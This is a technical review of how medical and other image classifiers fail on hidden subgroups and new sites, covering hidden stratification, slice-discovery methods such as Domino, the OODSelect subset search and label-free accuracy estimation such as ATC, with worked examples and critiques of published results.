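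Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to clinicians. A small hospital could do the same while it collects cases, but at about 50 cases every five and a half months, it would need nearly two years to reach 200.

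## Subgroups hidden inside a single class label

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients usually gets one score per diagnosis, but a diagnosis can cover cases that look different and carry different risks. A pneumothorax, for example, is a lung that has collapsed because air has leaked into the space around it. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. X-ray datasets give both the same label, so a model can score well by recognising the drain in treated cases.

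Suppose 80% of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain. A model that finds all of those and none of the others has a sensitivity of 80%, yet doctors have already treated every case it finds. Splitting the results by hospital won't expose the problem if each hospital has the same mix of treated and untreated patients, because the sensitivity will be 80% at each one.

A labelled class can contain unlabelled subgroups on which a model's accuracy differs widely. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). Hospital records seldom solve it because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have.

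### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a neural network trained on CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the team scored the model separately on images with and without them.

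| | All cases | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity at 50% specificity | 94% | 99% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | – | 90% | 60% |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. In the second row, the threshold is so low that half of the patients without a pneumothorax trigger an alarm. Even then, the model missed 15% of the cases without a drain but only 1% of those with one.

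The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If they were all calculated using the same patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be 0.91, the average of the two subgroup AUCs weighted by their share of cases. The comparison groups must therefore differ somewhat, though probably not enough to explain the 0.17 gap between the subgroups.

### What makes a subgroup fail

The team expected a model to do badly on a subgroup that is rare, has unreliable labels, shows only subtle signs, or lacks a spuriously correlated feature that the model uses as a shortcut, such as the chest drain.

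They tested the effects of rarity and bad labels on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each divided into five equally common subclasses. They trained a network on only the broad labels, then measured its accuracy on each subclass. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on its class as a whole. They then retrained the network after making a single subclass rarer in the training data or corrupting its labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

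| Change to the subclass's training images | Dolphins | All marine mammals | Mountains | All outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 69 | 90 | 87 |
| Three quarters removed | 64 | 65 | 71 | 82 |
| A quarter given wrong labels | 73 | 67 | 73 | 82 |

Removing most of the mountain images cost 19 points on mountains but only 5 on the class that a normal report would show.

A model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test set, but it found only 90.0% of the subtle fractures and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone, a relatively rare type. The AUCs for these subgroups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so a team that reported only AUC would have missed the problem. The figure for subtle fractures is based on 38 cases and has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points.

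A model can perform poorly even on a common subgroup, as happened with MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Of the three kinds of abnormality that the team examined, degenerative joint disease was the most common, but the model detected it with an AUC of only 0.76, against 0.91 overall. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of these cases were originally labelled abnormal. Metal implants, which are very bright on an X-ray, were the rarest kind, but the model detected them best, with an AUC of 0.98.

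### Three ways to look for hidden subgroups

The most direct remedy is a fuller label scheme, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call *schema completion*. Before testing, experts list the subgroups that matter and label the test images by subgroup. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* gives similar advice and adds that the test set must include the information needed to identify each subgroup. Professional bodies could agree on such lists, but a list covers only the subgroups its writers thought of, and a new treatment can make it out of date.

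In an *error audit*, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for patterns, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. An audit can find a subgroup nobody had listed, but it depends on the expert recognizing the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice.

*Algorithmic measurement* uses software for the first pass. The team ran k-means, a standard clustering method, on the model's internal features for all test images of one class, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A doctor shown the two clusters might well have noticed the difference. The method failed on MURA, where images with implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

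Clusters can be useful even if nobody can name them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes GEORGE, a method that clusters a model's features within each class and then retrains the model to do better on the worst cluster. GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst true subclass by up to 22 points, with a modest effect on overall accuracy.

### How Domino searches for failing groups

Later methods search for groups of images that look alike and that the model tends to get wrong. Researchers call these groups *slices* and the task *slice discovery*. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used method that needs only labelled images and the model's predictions for them.

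Domino first converts each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. For photographs it uses CLIP, which gives a picture of a dog an embedding close to that of the word "dog".

It then sorts the images into a chosen number of slices. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction. Domino looks for the slices $S_j$ that maximise

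$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The embedding term favours slices whose images look alike, and the other two favour slices whose images share a label and a prediction. An X-ray of an untreated pneumothorax that the model classified as healthy would tend to fall in a slice with other missed cases that look similar. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the type of error and less to appearance.

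Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class to isolate what sets the slice apart. It then picks the closest match from a list of thousands of phrases.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known group on which the model did badly. They created these groups by making a subclass rare, tying it to a spurious correlation or corrupting its labels. Domino found the known group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the tests on photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of group.

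For spurious correlations in photographs, simply sorting the images by true label and prediction, which puts all the false negatives in one group, worked better than Domino's clustering. Reading through the missed cases may therefore work as well as a sophisticated search for a failure like the one with chest drains.

The choice of embedding also limits what such a search can find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that networks learn during training to ignore irrelevant variation in their input. If a scanner setting causes errors but barely changes the embedding, clustering will not separate the affected images. Domino also examines one model at a time, whereas OODSelect, the search by Salaudeen and colleagues, uses a population of models.

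### How many discoveries are false

Nobody has a full list of a model's failures on real data, so researchers usually plant some and check whether a method finds them. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained models on deliberately mislabelled groups, such as all images with zebras. On simple computer-generated images, four methods found 43% to 88% of the planted groups, and 2% to 9% of the groups they reported were false. On real photographs, the same methods found only 9% to 48%, even under a more lenient definition of success. The team could not calculate a false discovery rate for the photographs because the models may have had weaknesses that nobody planted.

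A search that selects errors can also mislead its user. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A search returns only the 10% that the model got wrong, so the user concludes that the model always fails on zebras with people.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues measured how often this kind of mistake happens. They showed groups of photographs to 15 computer-science students, who described in words where they thought the model was failing. The researchers then gathered photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below average. Of the descriptions they could test, 73% were correct when the groups came from Domino, 49% when they came from a rival method called PlaneSpot, and 35% when they were random collections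 of errors.

Descriptions were no more reliable when the photographs had a clear theme. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display fitted the student's description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. The three students who saw the same group all gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. *HiBug2* (2025) likewise notes that failing groups have no ground truth, because people describe and label the same data in different ways.

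Newer methods use more capable language and vision-language models but have not removed the problem. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four datasets with known failing groups and took the best-matching cluster for each group. The first number in each cell is the percentage of that cluster's ten most typical images that belonged to the known group, and the second is the percentage for the whole cluster. HiBug2 uses a vision-language model to tag images and then looks for combinations of tags associated with errors.

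| Known failing groups | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on water, water birds on land | 53 / 5 | 34 / 15 | 25 / 25 |
| Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 61 / 49 | 55 / 20 | 60 / 58 |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 75 / 58 | 64 / 26 | 40 / 34 |
| Unusual pairs of handwritten digits | 44 / 14 | 33 / 23 | 55 / 55 |

On the birds, just over half of Domino's top ten images belonged to the right group, but 95% of the whole cluster did not. These scores are also inflated, because choosing the best-matching cluster requires already knowing the right group. The descriptions could be wrong too. For one group of women the model misclassified, Domino's keywords included "man", and another language-based tool produced "native".

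CB-SLICE, the method the paper introduces, scored between 78% and 100% on the top-ten measure. It has an advantage because it clusters only the misclassified images. It works only with models that first predict named attributes, such as "blond hair", and then use them to predict the class.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical filter. A language model proposes conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits them. The filter keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves, which should remove many of the vision-language model's false matches. On the paper's own benchmark, 73% of the top ten objects belonged to the right group, compared with 63% for the best competing method.

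The benchmark makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because the team replaced the detectors' output with correct answers everywhere outside the groups its experts had defined. That left no stray errors to mislead a search. The filter also relies on the steepest trend found in any of many small sets of objects. Some of these sets may have only five members, and a steep trend among so few can easily arise by chance.

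In medical imaging, the groups on which a model fails are rarely known in advance. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of Domino to one set of chest X-rays and measured accuracy on another. They found subgroups with less than 60% accuracy, while most were around 90%. No group defined by recorded attributes such as age and sex had accuracy that low.

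The most striking result needs more caution. In a set of skin images, Domino found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate. The model must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. But Domino groups images partly by the model's prediction, and malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so any group of images that the model calls malignant is likely to consist mostly of false alarms, whatever they look like. The group is useful only if its lesions also share a visible feature that would identify new ones.

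### Can any dataset be split until some group fails?

A fair objection is that every imperfect model fails on some group, since the examples it gets wrong form a group with 0% accuracy. Some small groups also score low by chance, as some cameras with few photographs do, and a search through hundreds of groups will find them.

To test whether chance could explain the differences in accuracy between CIFAR-100 subclasses, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subclass labels within each class. The variance in accuracy between the resulting random groups was on average 66% lower than between the real subclasses, so chance could account for only about a third of the variance.

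A team that finds subgroups by searching needs fresh data to check them. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a procedure called JANUS, which they tried on a language model. The auditor lists properties of the test questions, such as length, in advance and splits the questions into two sets. On the first set, JANUS compares each property's effect on the error rate with the effects of randomly shuffled properties. A property that stands out must then show a difference in error rate of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on the second set.

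JANUS confirmed a strong pattern in 160 questions about linked tables, where the model was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest. On samples from two public benchmarks, a search tool found groups with high error rates, but none of the 48 properties the auditors had listed passed even the first stage.

The researchers also shuffled the errors so that any pattern found would be false. The first stage alone produced at least one false pattern in 10% to 23% of trials. The check on fresh questions reduced this to between 3% and 9%, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons followed by the same check reduced it to under 2%.

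As with small sites, strict checks reject some real failures. In simulations with equally small samples, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was at least 36 points.

Statistics cannot show whether a failure matters. The AUCs for degenerative joint disease and for pneumothorax without a drain were almost equal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the joint disease result unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. But patients with a pneumothorax and no drain could die if nobody notices the collapsed lung.

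A plausible cause makes a discovered failure more credible and suggests how to fix it, but the cause also needs testing. A mammography study, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, found that a model was more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. The link remained after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age, any of which could have produced it indirectly.

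An obvious cause can also be incomplete. In the bird dataset, a water background seems to only partly explain why a model mistakes land birds for water birds, since Konforti and colleagues' model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In one cluster of errors, the model had misclassified the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

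The cause of the chest-drain gap is also partly unknown. Untreated pneumothoraces are often small, and radiologists commonly miss them too, so some of the gap may arise because the images are harder to read rather than because the model relies on the drain. Comparing pneumothoraces of similar size with and without drains would help separate the two explanations. The answer would affect how developers retrain the model, but either way the model misses more of the patients who still need treatment.

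## Searching a test set for subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether a test set contains images on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse. Their search method, OODSelect, uses the answers of hundreds or thousands of models, whereas slice discovery looks for one model's errors.

### How OODSelect works

For each dataset, the team first trained many models on the same in-distribution data. It trained 1,800 for chest X-rays and between 710 and 4,200 for each of the others. The image models covered more than 35 architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to recent transformers. Some started from pretrained weights and others from scratch.

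The team then measures each model's accuracy on held-out ID data and records which OOD images it classifies correctly. Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ gets image $j$ right and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s_j$ be 1 if image $j$ belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. Model $i$'s accuracy on a subset of $S$ images is

$$\mathrm{acc}_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j$$

For a fixed $S$, the aim is to find the subset on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across models, with both accuracies on the probit scale. A correlation of −1 means the models lie exactly on a downward-sloping line.

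Nobody could try every subset, since there are about $10^{42}$ ways to choose just ten of the 71,433 X-rays. OODSelect therefore lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The correlation term favours images on which better models do worse. The other term penalises selections whose total weight differs from $S$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, and most of them end up close to 0 or 1.

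The search can get stuck. At one Camelyon17 hospital, it reached a correlation of −0.91 with 1,000 patches and −0.99 with 5,000, but 0.07 with 2,500. A subset where better models do worse may therefore exist even if the search doesn't find it.

A search this flexible could also overfit to quirks of the particular models. To guard against this, the team uses 60% of the models to select images and 20% to tune the search. The reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

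### What the search found

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset with a reversal in each test set. In PACS, models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons, then classify sketches. VLCS combines four collections of everyday photographs and holds one out for testing. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme ones cannot dominate it.

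| Test set | Examples | Largest subset | Share | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
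| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For the X-rays, the paper's main plot shows a correlation of 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset. Its detailed results, used in the table, give 0.85 and −0.46. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but both sets of figures show a reversal. The reversal was stronger in smaller subsets, with a correlation of −0.99 for 30,000 X-rays, or 42% of the set. It faded in larger subsets, where the correlation was −0.02 at 60,000 X-rays, 0.46 at 65,000 and 0.85 at 70,000.

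Several of these test sets come from a single site: the X-rays from one institution, each Camelyon17 set from one hospital, and the Terra Incognita photographs from one camera location. The full-set correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 are therefore positive trends at individual sites. (Neither hospital is the one with 85,054 patches where Miller and colleagues found no clear trend.) The reversals occur within single sites, so reporting a separate score for each hospital or camera would also have hidden them.

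### Chance, outliers and difficult images

Accuracy on random subsets still rose with ID accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, so the reversal does not come from using fewer images. Chance agreement among the models is also an unlikely cause. The search used about 1,080 models, enough that an image unrelated to ID accuracy would typically show a correlation of only about 0.03 in either direction, and the reversal also appeared in models that were not used in the search.

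Because similar architectures might still share quirks, the team repeated the search with separate architecture families, for example choosing images with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. The correlations weakened, but the conclusions held. The paper's example is the X-ray dataset, which has the strongest reversals.

Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outliers, leave their conclusions unchanged. This holds for X-rays, but at Camelyon17's hospital 5 and in PACS, the rank correlation on the largest subset is positive. This can happen if a few weak models do unusually well on the subset while the rest follow a slightly rising trend. By rank correlation, the largest reversed subset has 15,000 patches at hospital 5 (10% of the set instead of 41%) and 20 sketches in PACS.

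The team also compared its subsets with the images that models misclassified most often. It reports correlations near zero for those images and concludes that OODSelect finds something other than difficult images. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays, the correlation is exactly 0.00, probably because every model gets all of them wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. Larger sets of hard images have negative correlations, −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 for 500 patches from hospital 5. OODSelect reached −0.98 with 7,500 X-rays, so difficulty seems to explain some, but not most, of the effect.

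Unusual appearance explains these subsets even less. When the team selected the images whose CLIP embeddings lay farthest from those of the training images, the correlations were often positive, so better models often did better on those images.

### Vision-language models and automatic descriptions

The reversals disappeared in vision-language models that classified the images *zero-shot*, meaning without training on the dataset. On the OODSelect subsets, their lowest correlations were 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17.

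Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. The "ID" images are not really in-distribution for a model that never trained on them. The models may also have seen these public datasets during pretraining, which would make all the images familiar. Kaplun and colleagues also found that pretraining removed most of the falling trends on individual images. A team choosing between vision-language models therefore cannot assume that the models will do poorly on the published subsets.

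It is also hard to say what the selected images have in common. In Terra Incognita, the selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones stood in the centre of daylight pictures. The team tried to automate such descriptions by having one model caption the images, another propose differences from the training images, and a third rank the proposals.

The descriptions were unreliable, and included "extreme weather conditions" for the PACS sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for the everyday photographs in VLCS. The method also compared the selected images with the training images rather than with the rest of the OOD set, so even an accurate description, such as "motion blur" for Terra Incognita, might apply to every photograph from the new camera.

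The paper also cites overlap between subsets as a sign of coherence. Separate searches for subsets of different sizes selected many of the same images, more than expected by chance. This shows that the search is stable, but the images could share a statistical property, such as wrong labels, without looking alike.

### Does a falling trend reveal a spurious correlation?

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations. An invented example shows how pooling could hide a reversal. Suppose a marker on the X-ray matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients at the training hospital. Model A uses only the lungs and is right for 80% of patients, whatever their marker shows. Model B uses only the marker, so it has the higher ID accuracy, at 90%.

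At a new hospital, the marker matches the diagnosis for 85% of patients. Model B is still more accurate than model A overall, at 85% to 80%, and the pooled trend rises. But among the 15% of patients whose marker is misleading, B is always wrong and A is right 80% of the time. If the marker matched for only 70% of patients, B would be less accurate than A overall, and the problem would show in the pooled trend.

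The related paper on misspecified benchmarks by Salaudeen and colleagues derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse in the new data or become weak enough compared with the noise. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still show accuracy on the line.

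According to Stanford HAI, the researchers recommend prioritizing benchmarks without accuracy on the line. They also suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations in the data.

Salaudeen and colleagues present OODSelect as a way to extract such benchmarks from existing datasets. A harmful shift in a spurious correlation breaks the line, but so can added random noise, as Miller and colleagues showed. Wrong labels can even reverse the line, because a better model gives the true answer more often and that answer is scored as a mistake. OODSelect has no filter for wrong labels, whereas Kaplun and colleagues used one for their 1,000-image set.

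A few wrong labels could produce a large reversed subset. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, and for each extra point of ID accuracy:

| X-rays | Number | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled | 100 | −1 point |
| Equally easy or hard for every model | 600 | 0 |
| All others | 300 | +1 point |

Accuracy on the full set rises by 0.2 points for each point of ID accuracy. If the search drops 210 of the 300 X-rays in the last row, accuracy on the remaining 790 falls by 0.01 points for each point of ID accuracy. If there is no scatter around this trend, the correlation is −1, even though only 100 of the 790 X-rays show a falling trend. OODSelect can therefore reverse the trend on a larger share of a test set than the share of images on which better models do worse.

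Wrong labels may not be the main cause of the published reversals. If they were, better vision-language models should also do worse on the affected subsets, but they tended to do better on those from VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita. Their positive correlations on medical images are weaker evidence, because general models may score close to chance there, and their accuracy would then mostly reflect which answer they tend to give.

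X-rays with no abnormal finding make up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set, so the search on X-rays also did not simply pick out one class. A general tendency to answer "healthy" therefore cannot explain the reversal by itself.

Some independent evidence suggests that spurious correlations matter. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict a model's accuracy without labels, and they failed on datasets where a strong spurious correlation defined the subgroups. When it instead split PACS by object category, five of the methods still worked, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, so dividing a dataset does not by itself cause the failure. The study did not examine the OODSelect subsets, so it cannot show what caused their reversals.

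The paper's controls do not include running OODSelect on the ID test set, which would be a useful comparison. In the marker example, 10% of patients at the training hospital also have a misleading marker, and model B fails on all of them. Kaplun and colleagues found images with falling trends in both familiar and unfamiliar test sets. If OODSelect could reverse the trend in similar shares of the ID and OOD test sets, we could learn little from the reversals about what changes at a new site.

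Researchers also disagree about what counts as a spurious correlation. Some hold that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps in aggregate on the new data, as the marker does when it matches for 85% of patients. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that biases such as the link between occupation and gender can persist across both training and test data and still harm the people they misrepresent. Under either definition, the patients with misleading markers get worse results from the model with the better pooled score.

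### New models but the same images

The reversal also appeared in held-out models of the same general kinds. A hospital needs to know whether it extends to new patients, but the team did not test the subsets on new images. Each subset is a list of images, with no rule for deciding whether a new X-ray belongs to it. The search also depended on the labels, because it selected images using the record of right and wrong answers.

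To test this, a team could split the X-rays in half by patient, run OODSelect on one half, and train a classifier to recognise the selected X-rays from their appearance alone. The team would then apply the classifier to the other half and check whether better models also did worse on the X-rays it picked out. If they did, the reversal would occur in a recognisable kind of X-ray that a hospital could look for in advance.

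The paper claims, without enough evidence, that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest. Its evidence for the pleural conditions is that the "Pleural Other" category had a prevalence of 68% in the 55,000-image subset and 61% in the full set. The condition was therefore more common in the subset, but this doesn't show that accuracy fell for patients who had it.

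The percentages are also hard to interpret. They cannot be shares of all the X-rays, because 68% with a pleural condition and 39% with no finding would add up to more than 100%. They may be shares of only the X-rays with a recorded entry for the given condition.

Accuracy for a condition can rise with ID accuracy overall even if the condition is common in the subset. Suppose that, for each extra point of ID accuracy, accuracy for the condition falls by 0.1 points inside the subset and rises by 2 points outside it. If 85% of the X-rays with the condition are in the subset, accuracy for the condition still rises by about 0.2 points overall. It would fall only if more than 95% of them were in the subset. The team could determine the overall trend by scoring every model on all the X-rays with the condition.

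Public accounts have made the result sound even stronger. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, who coauthored the paper, saying the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.46 doesn't show this. If the models' scores are normally distributed, this correlation means that the model with higher ID accuracy does worse on the subset in about 65% of pairs. The claim is closer to the evidence for the 30,000 X-rays with a correlation of −0.99, where the same calculation gives about 95%.

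The correlation also doesn't show how many points a better model loses on the subset. That loss is limited, because a model with higher full-set accuracy must make up for its losses on the 55,000 X-rays in the subset with gains on the 16,433 outside it. If it gains 10 points outside the subset, it can lose only about 3 points inside before its full-set accuracy falls. A 3-point loss would still mean 1,650 more X-rays classified wrongly in the subset.

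As of December 2026, no one appears to have replicated the OODSelect results or published a rebuttal. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference version's abstract that the positive trend "can be an artifact" of pooling, while another version says it "is often" one. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The team has released its code and the selected subsets, and estimates that reproducing the experiments takes 106 to 350 GPU hours per dataset. Many university groups have enough computing power to run the missing tests.

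## Estimating accuracy at a new site without labels

OODSelect works only on labelled images. A newly installed camera soon has thousands of photographs that nobody has labelled, and a hospital trying out a model may wait months to confirm enough diagnoses. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy at a new site from the unlabelled images and the model's answers. Yu and colleagues call this task *performance prediction*, to distinguish it from testing on labelled data.

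### Why no method can work at every site

Suppose two hospitals have identical sets of X-rays, all with the same faint shadow on one lung, and a model answers "pneumonia" every time.

- At the first hospital, 90% of these patients have pneumonia, so the model is 90% accurate.
- At the second, 90% have old scars instead, so the model is 10% accurate.

Any estimate based only on the images and the model's answers must be the same for both hospitals, so it is wrong by at least 40 points at one of them. Collecting more X-rays doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that more unlabelled data tells a team more about the images at the new site, but not about how they relate to the labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*,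 that a team can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between images and labels.

Two assumptions about how the new site differs are common. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of images changes, but a given image still has the same chance of each label. Under *label shift*, the mix of labels changes, but images with a given label still look the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes covariate shift as the usual assumption. Under this assumption, a team can reweight its labelled images to resemble the new mix and calculate accuracy on the reweighted set.

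The two assumptions can give different answers from the same data. At hospital A in the earlier example, the model flagged 240 of 1,000 patients. Of the flagged patients, 160 were sick, as were 40 of the 760 unflagged patients. At a new hospital, the model flags 450 of 1,000 patients.

| Assumption about the new hospital | Sick patients | Accuracy | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and unflagged patients are as likely to be sick as before | 329 | 82% | 67% |
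| The model still flags 80% of sick and 10% of healthy patients | 500 | 85% | 89% |

The unlabelled data fit both rows equally well. The rows have similar accuracies, but a third of the alerts are false in one and only a ninth in the other.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier gives each image a probability for every class, and the highest of these is its *confidence*. The simplest estimate of accuracy at a new site is the average confidence there:

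$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \overline{\mathrm{conf}}_{\text{new}}$$

This is correct if the model is *calibrated* at the new site, so that it is right on 70% of the images where its confidence is 70%, and so on. Networks calibrated on familiar data seldom stay calibrated on unfamiliar data. A second method, *difference of confidences*, starts from the known ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence:

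$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}} - (\overline{\mathrm{conf}}_{\text{ID}} - \overline{\mathrm{conf}}_{\text{new}})$$

Garg and colleagues introduced a third, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). The team chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of ID images with confidence of at least $t$ equals the ID accuracy. The share of new images that reach the same threshold is the estimate:

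$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{ID}}}\sum_{i \in \text{ID}} \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{conf}_i \ge t] = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\sum_{i \in \text{new}} \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{conf}_i \ge t]$$

For example, suppose a model has an ID accuracy of 80% and its confidence takes five values:

| Confidence | Share of ID photographs | Share at the new camera |
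|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 30% |
| 85% | 20% | 15% |
| 75% | 10% | 15% |
| 55% | 10% | 20% |
| 45% | 10% | 20% |

The top three rows contain 80% of the ID photographs, so the threshold can be anywhere between 55% and 75%. At the new camera, 60% of the photographs are above the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence is 82% on the ID photographs and 72.5% at the new camera, so the first method estimates 72.5% and the second estimates 70.5%. Finding out which of the three estimates is closest would require labels from the new camera.

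Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many kinds of shift. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for models calibrated on in-distribution data. In the last row, the classes are familiar but include new subclasses, such as species of bear that were missing from the "bear" class in training.

| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
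|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet-style photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| CivilComments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Animals, familiar subclasses | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subclasses | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its error almost tripled when the subclasses were new. New cameras often bring this kind of change because they photograph local species and varieties. The figures are also averages over several test sets, so the error for one region or camera could be much larger.

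In a simple mathematical model, Garg and colleagues showed that ATC can still estimate accuracy when a spurious correlation weakens at the new site. The classifier uses one reliable feature and one spurious one, and it makes mistakes only where the spurious feature is misleading. If such examples become more common but are otherwise unchanged, the share of examples below the threshold grows at the same rate as the error. ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature also becomes weaker, as it might at a camera where every animal is far away.

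Real models can also make confident mistakes. The model that answers "raccoon" at every stream may be very confident when it labels photographs of deer at a new stream. Those photographs would all score above the threshold, so ATC would count them as correct.

### Agreement between models

Another approach trains two models that differ only in their random seed and uses the share of examples on which they agree as the accuracy estimate. This share is often close to the models' accuracy on data from the same distribution as the training data, but it is less reliable as an estimate at a new site. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the estimate was off by an average of 5.7 percentage points on FMoW and 17.9 on the Amazon reviews.

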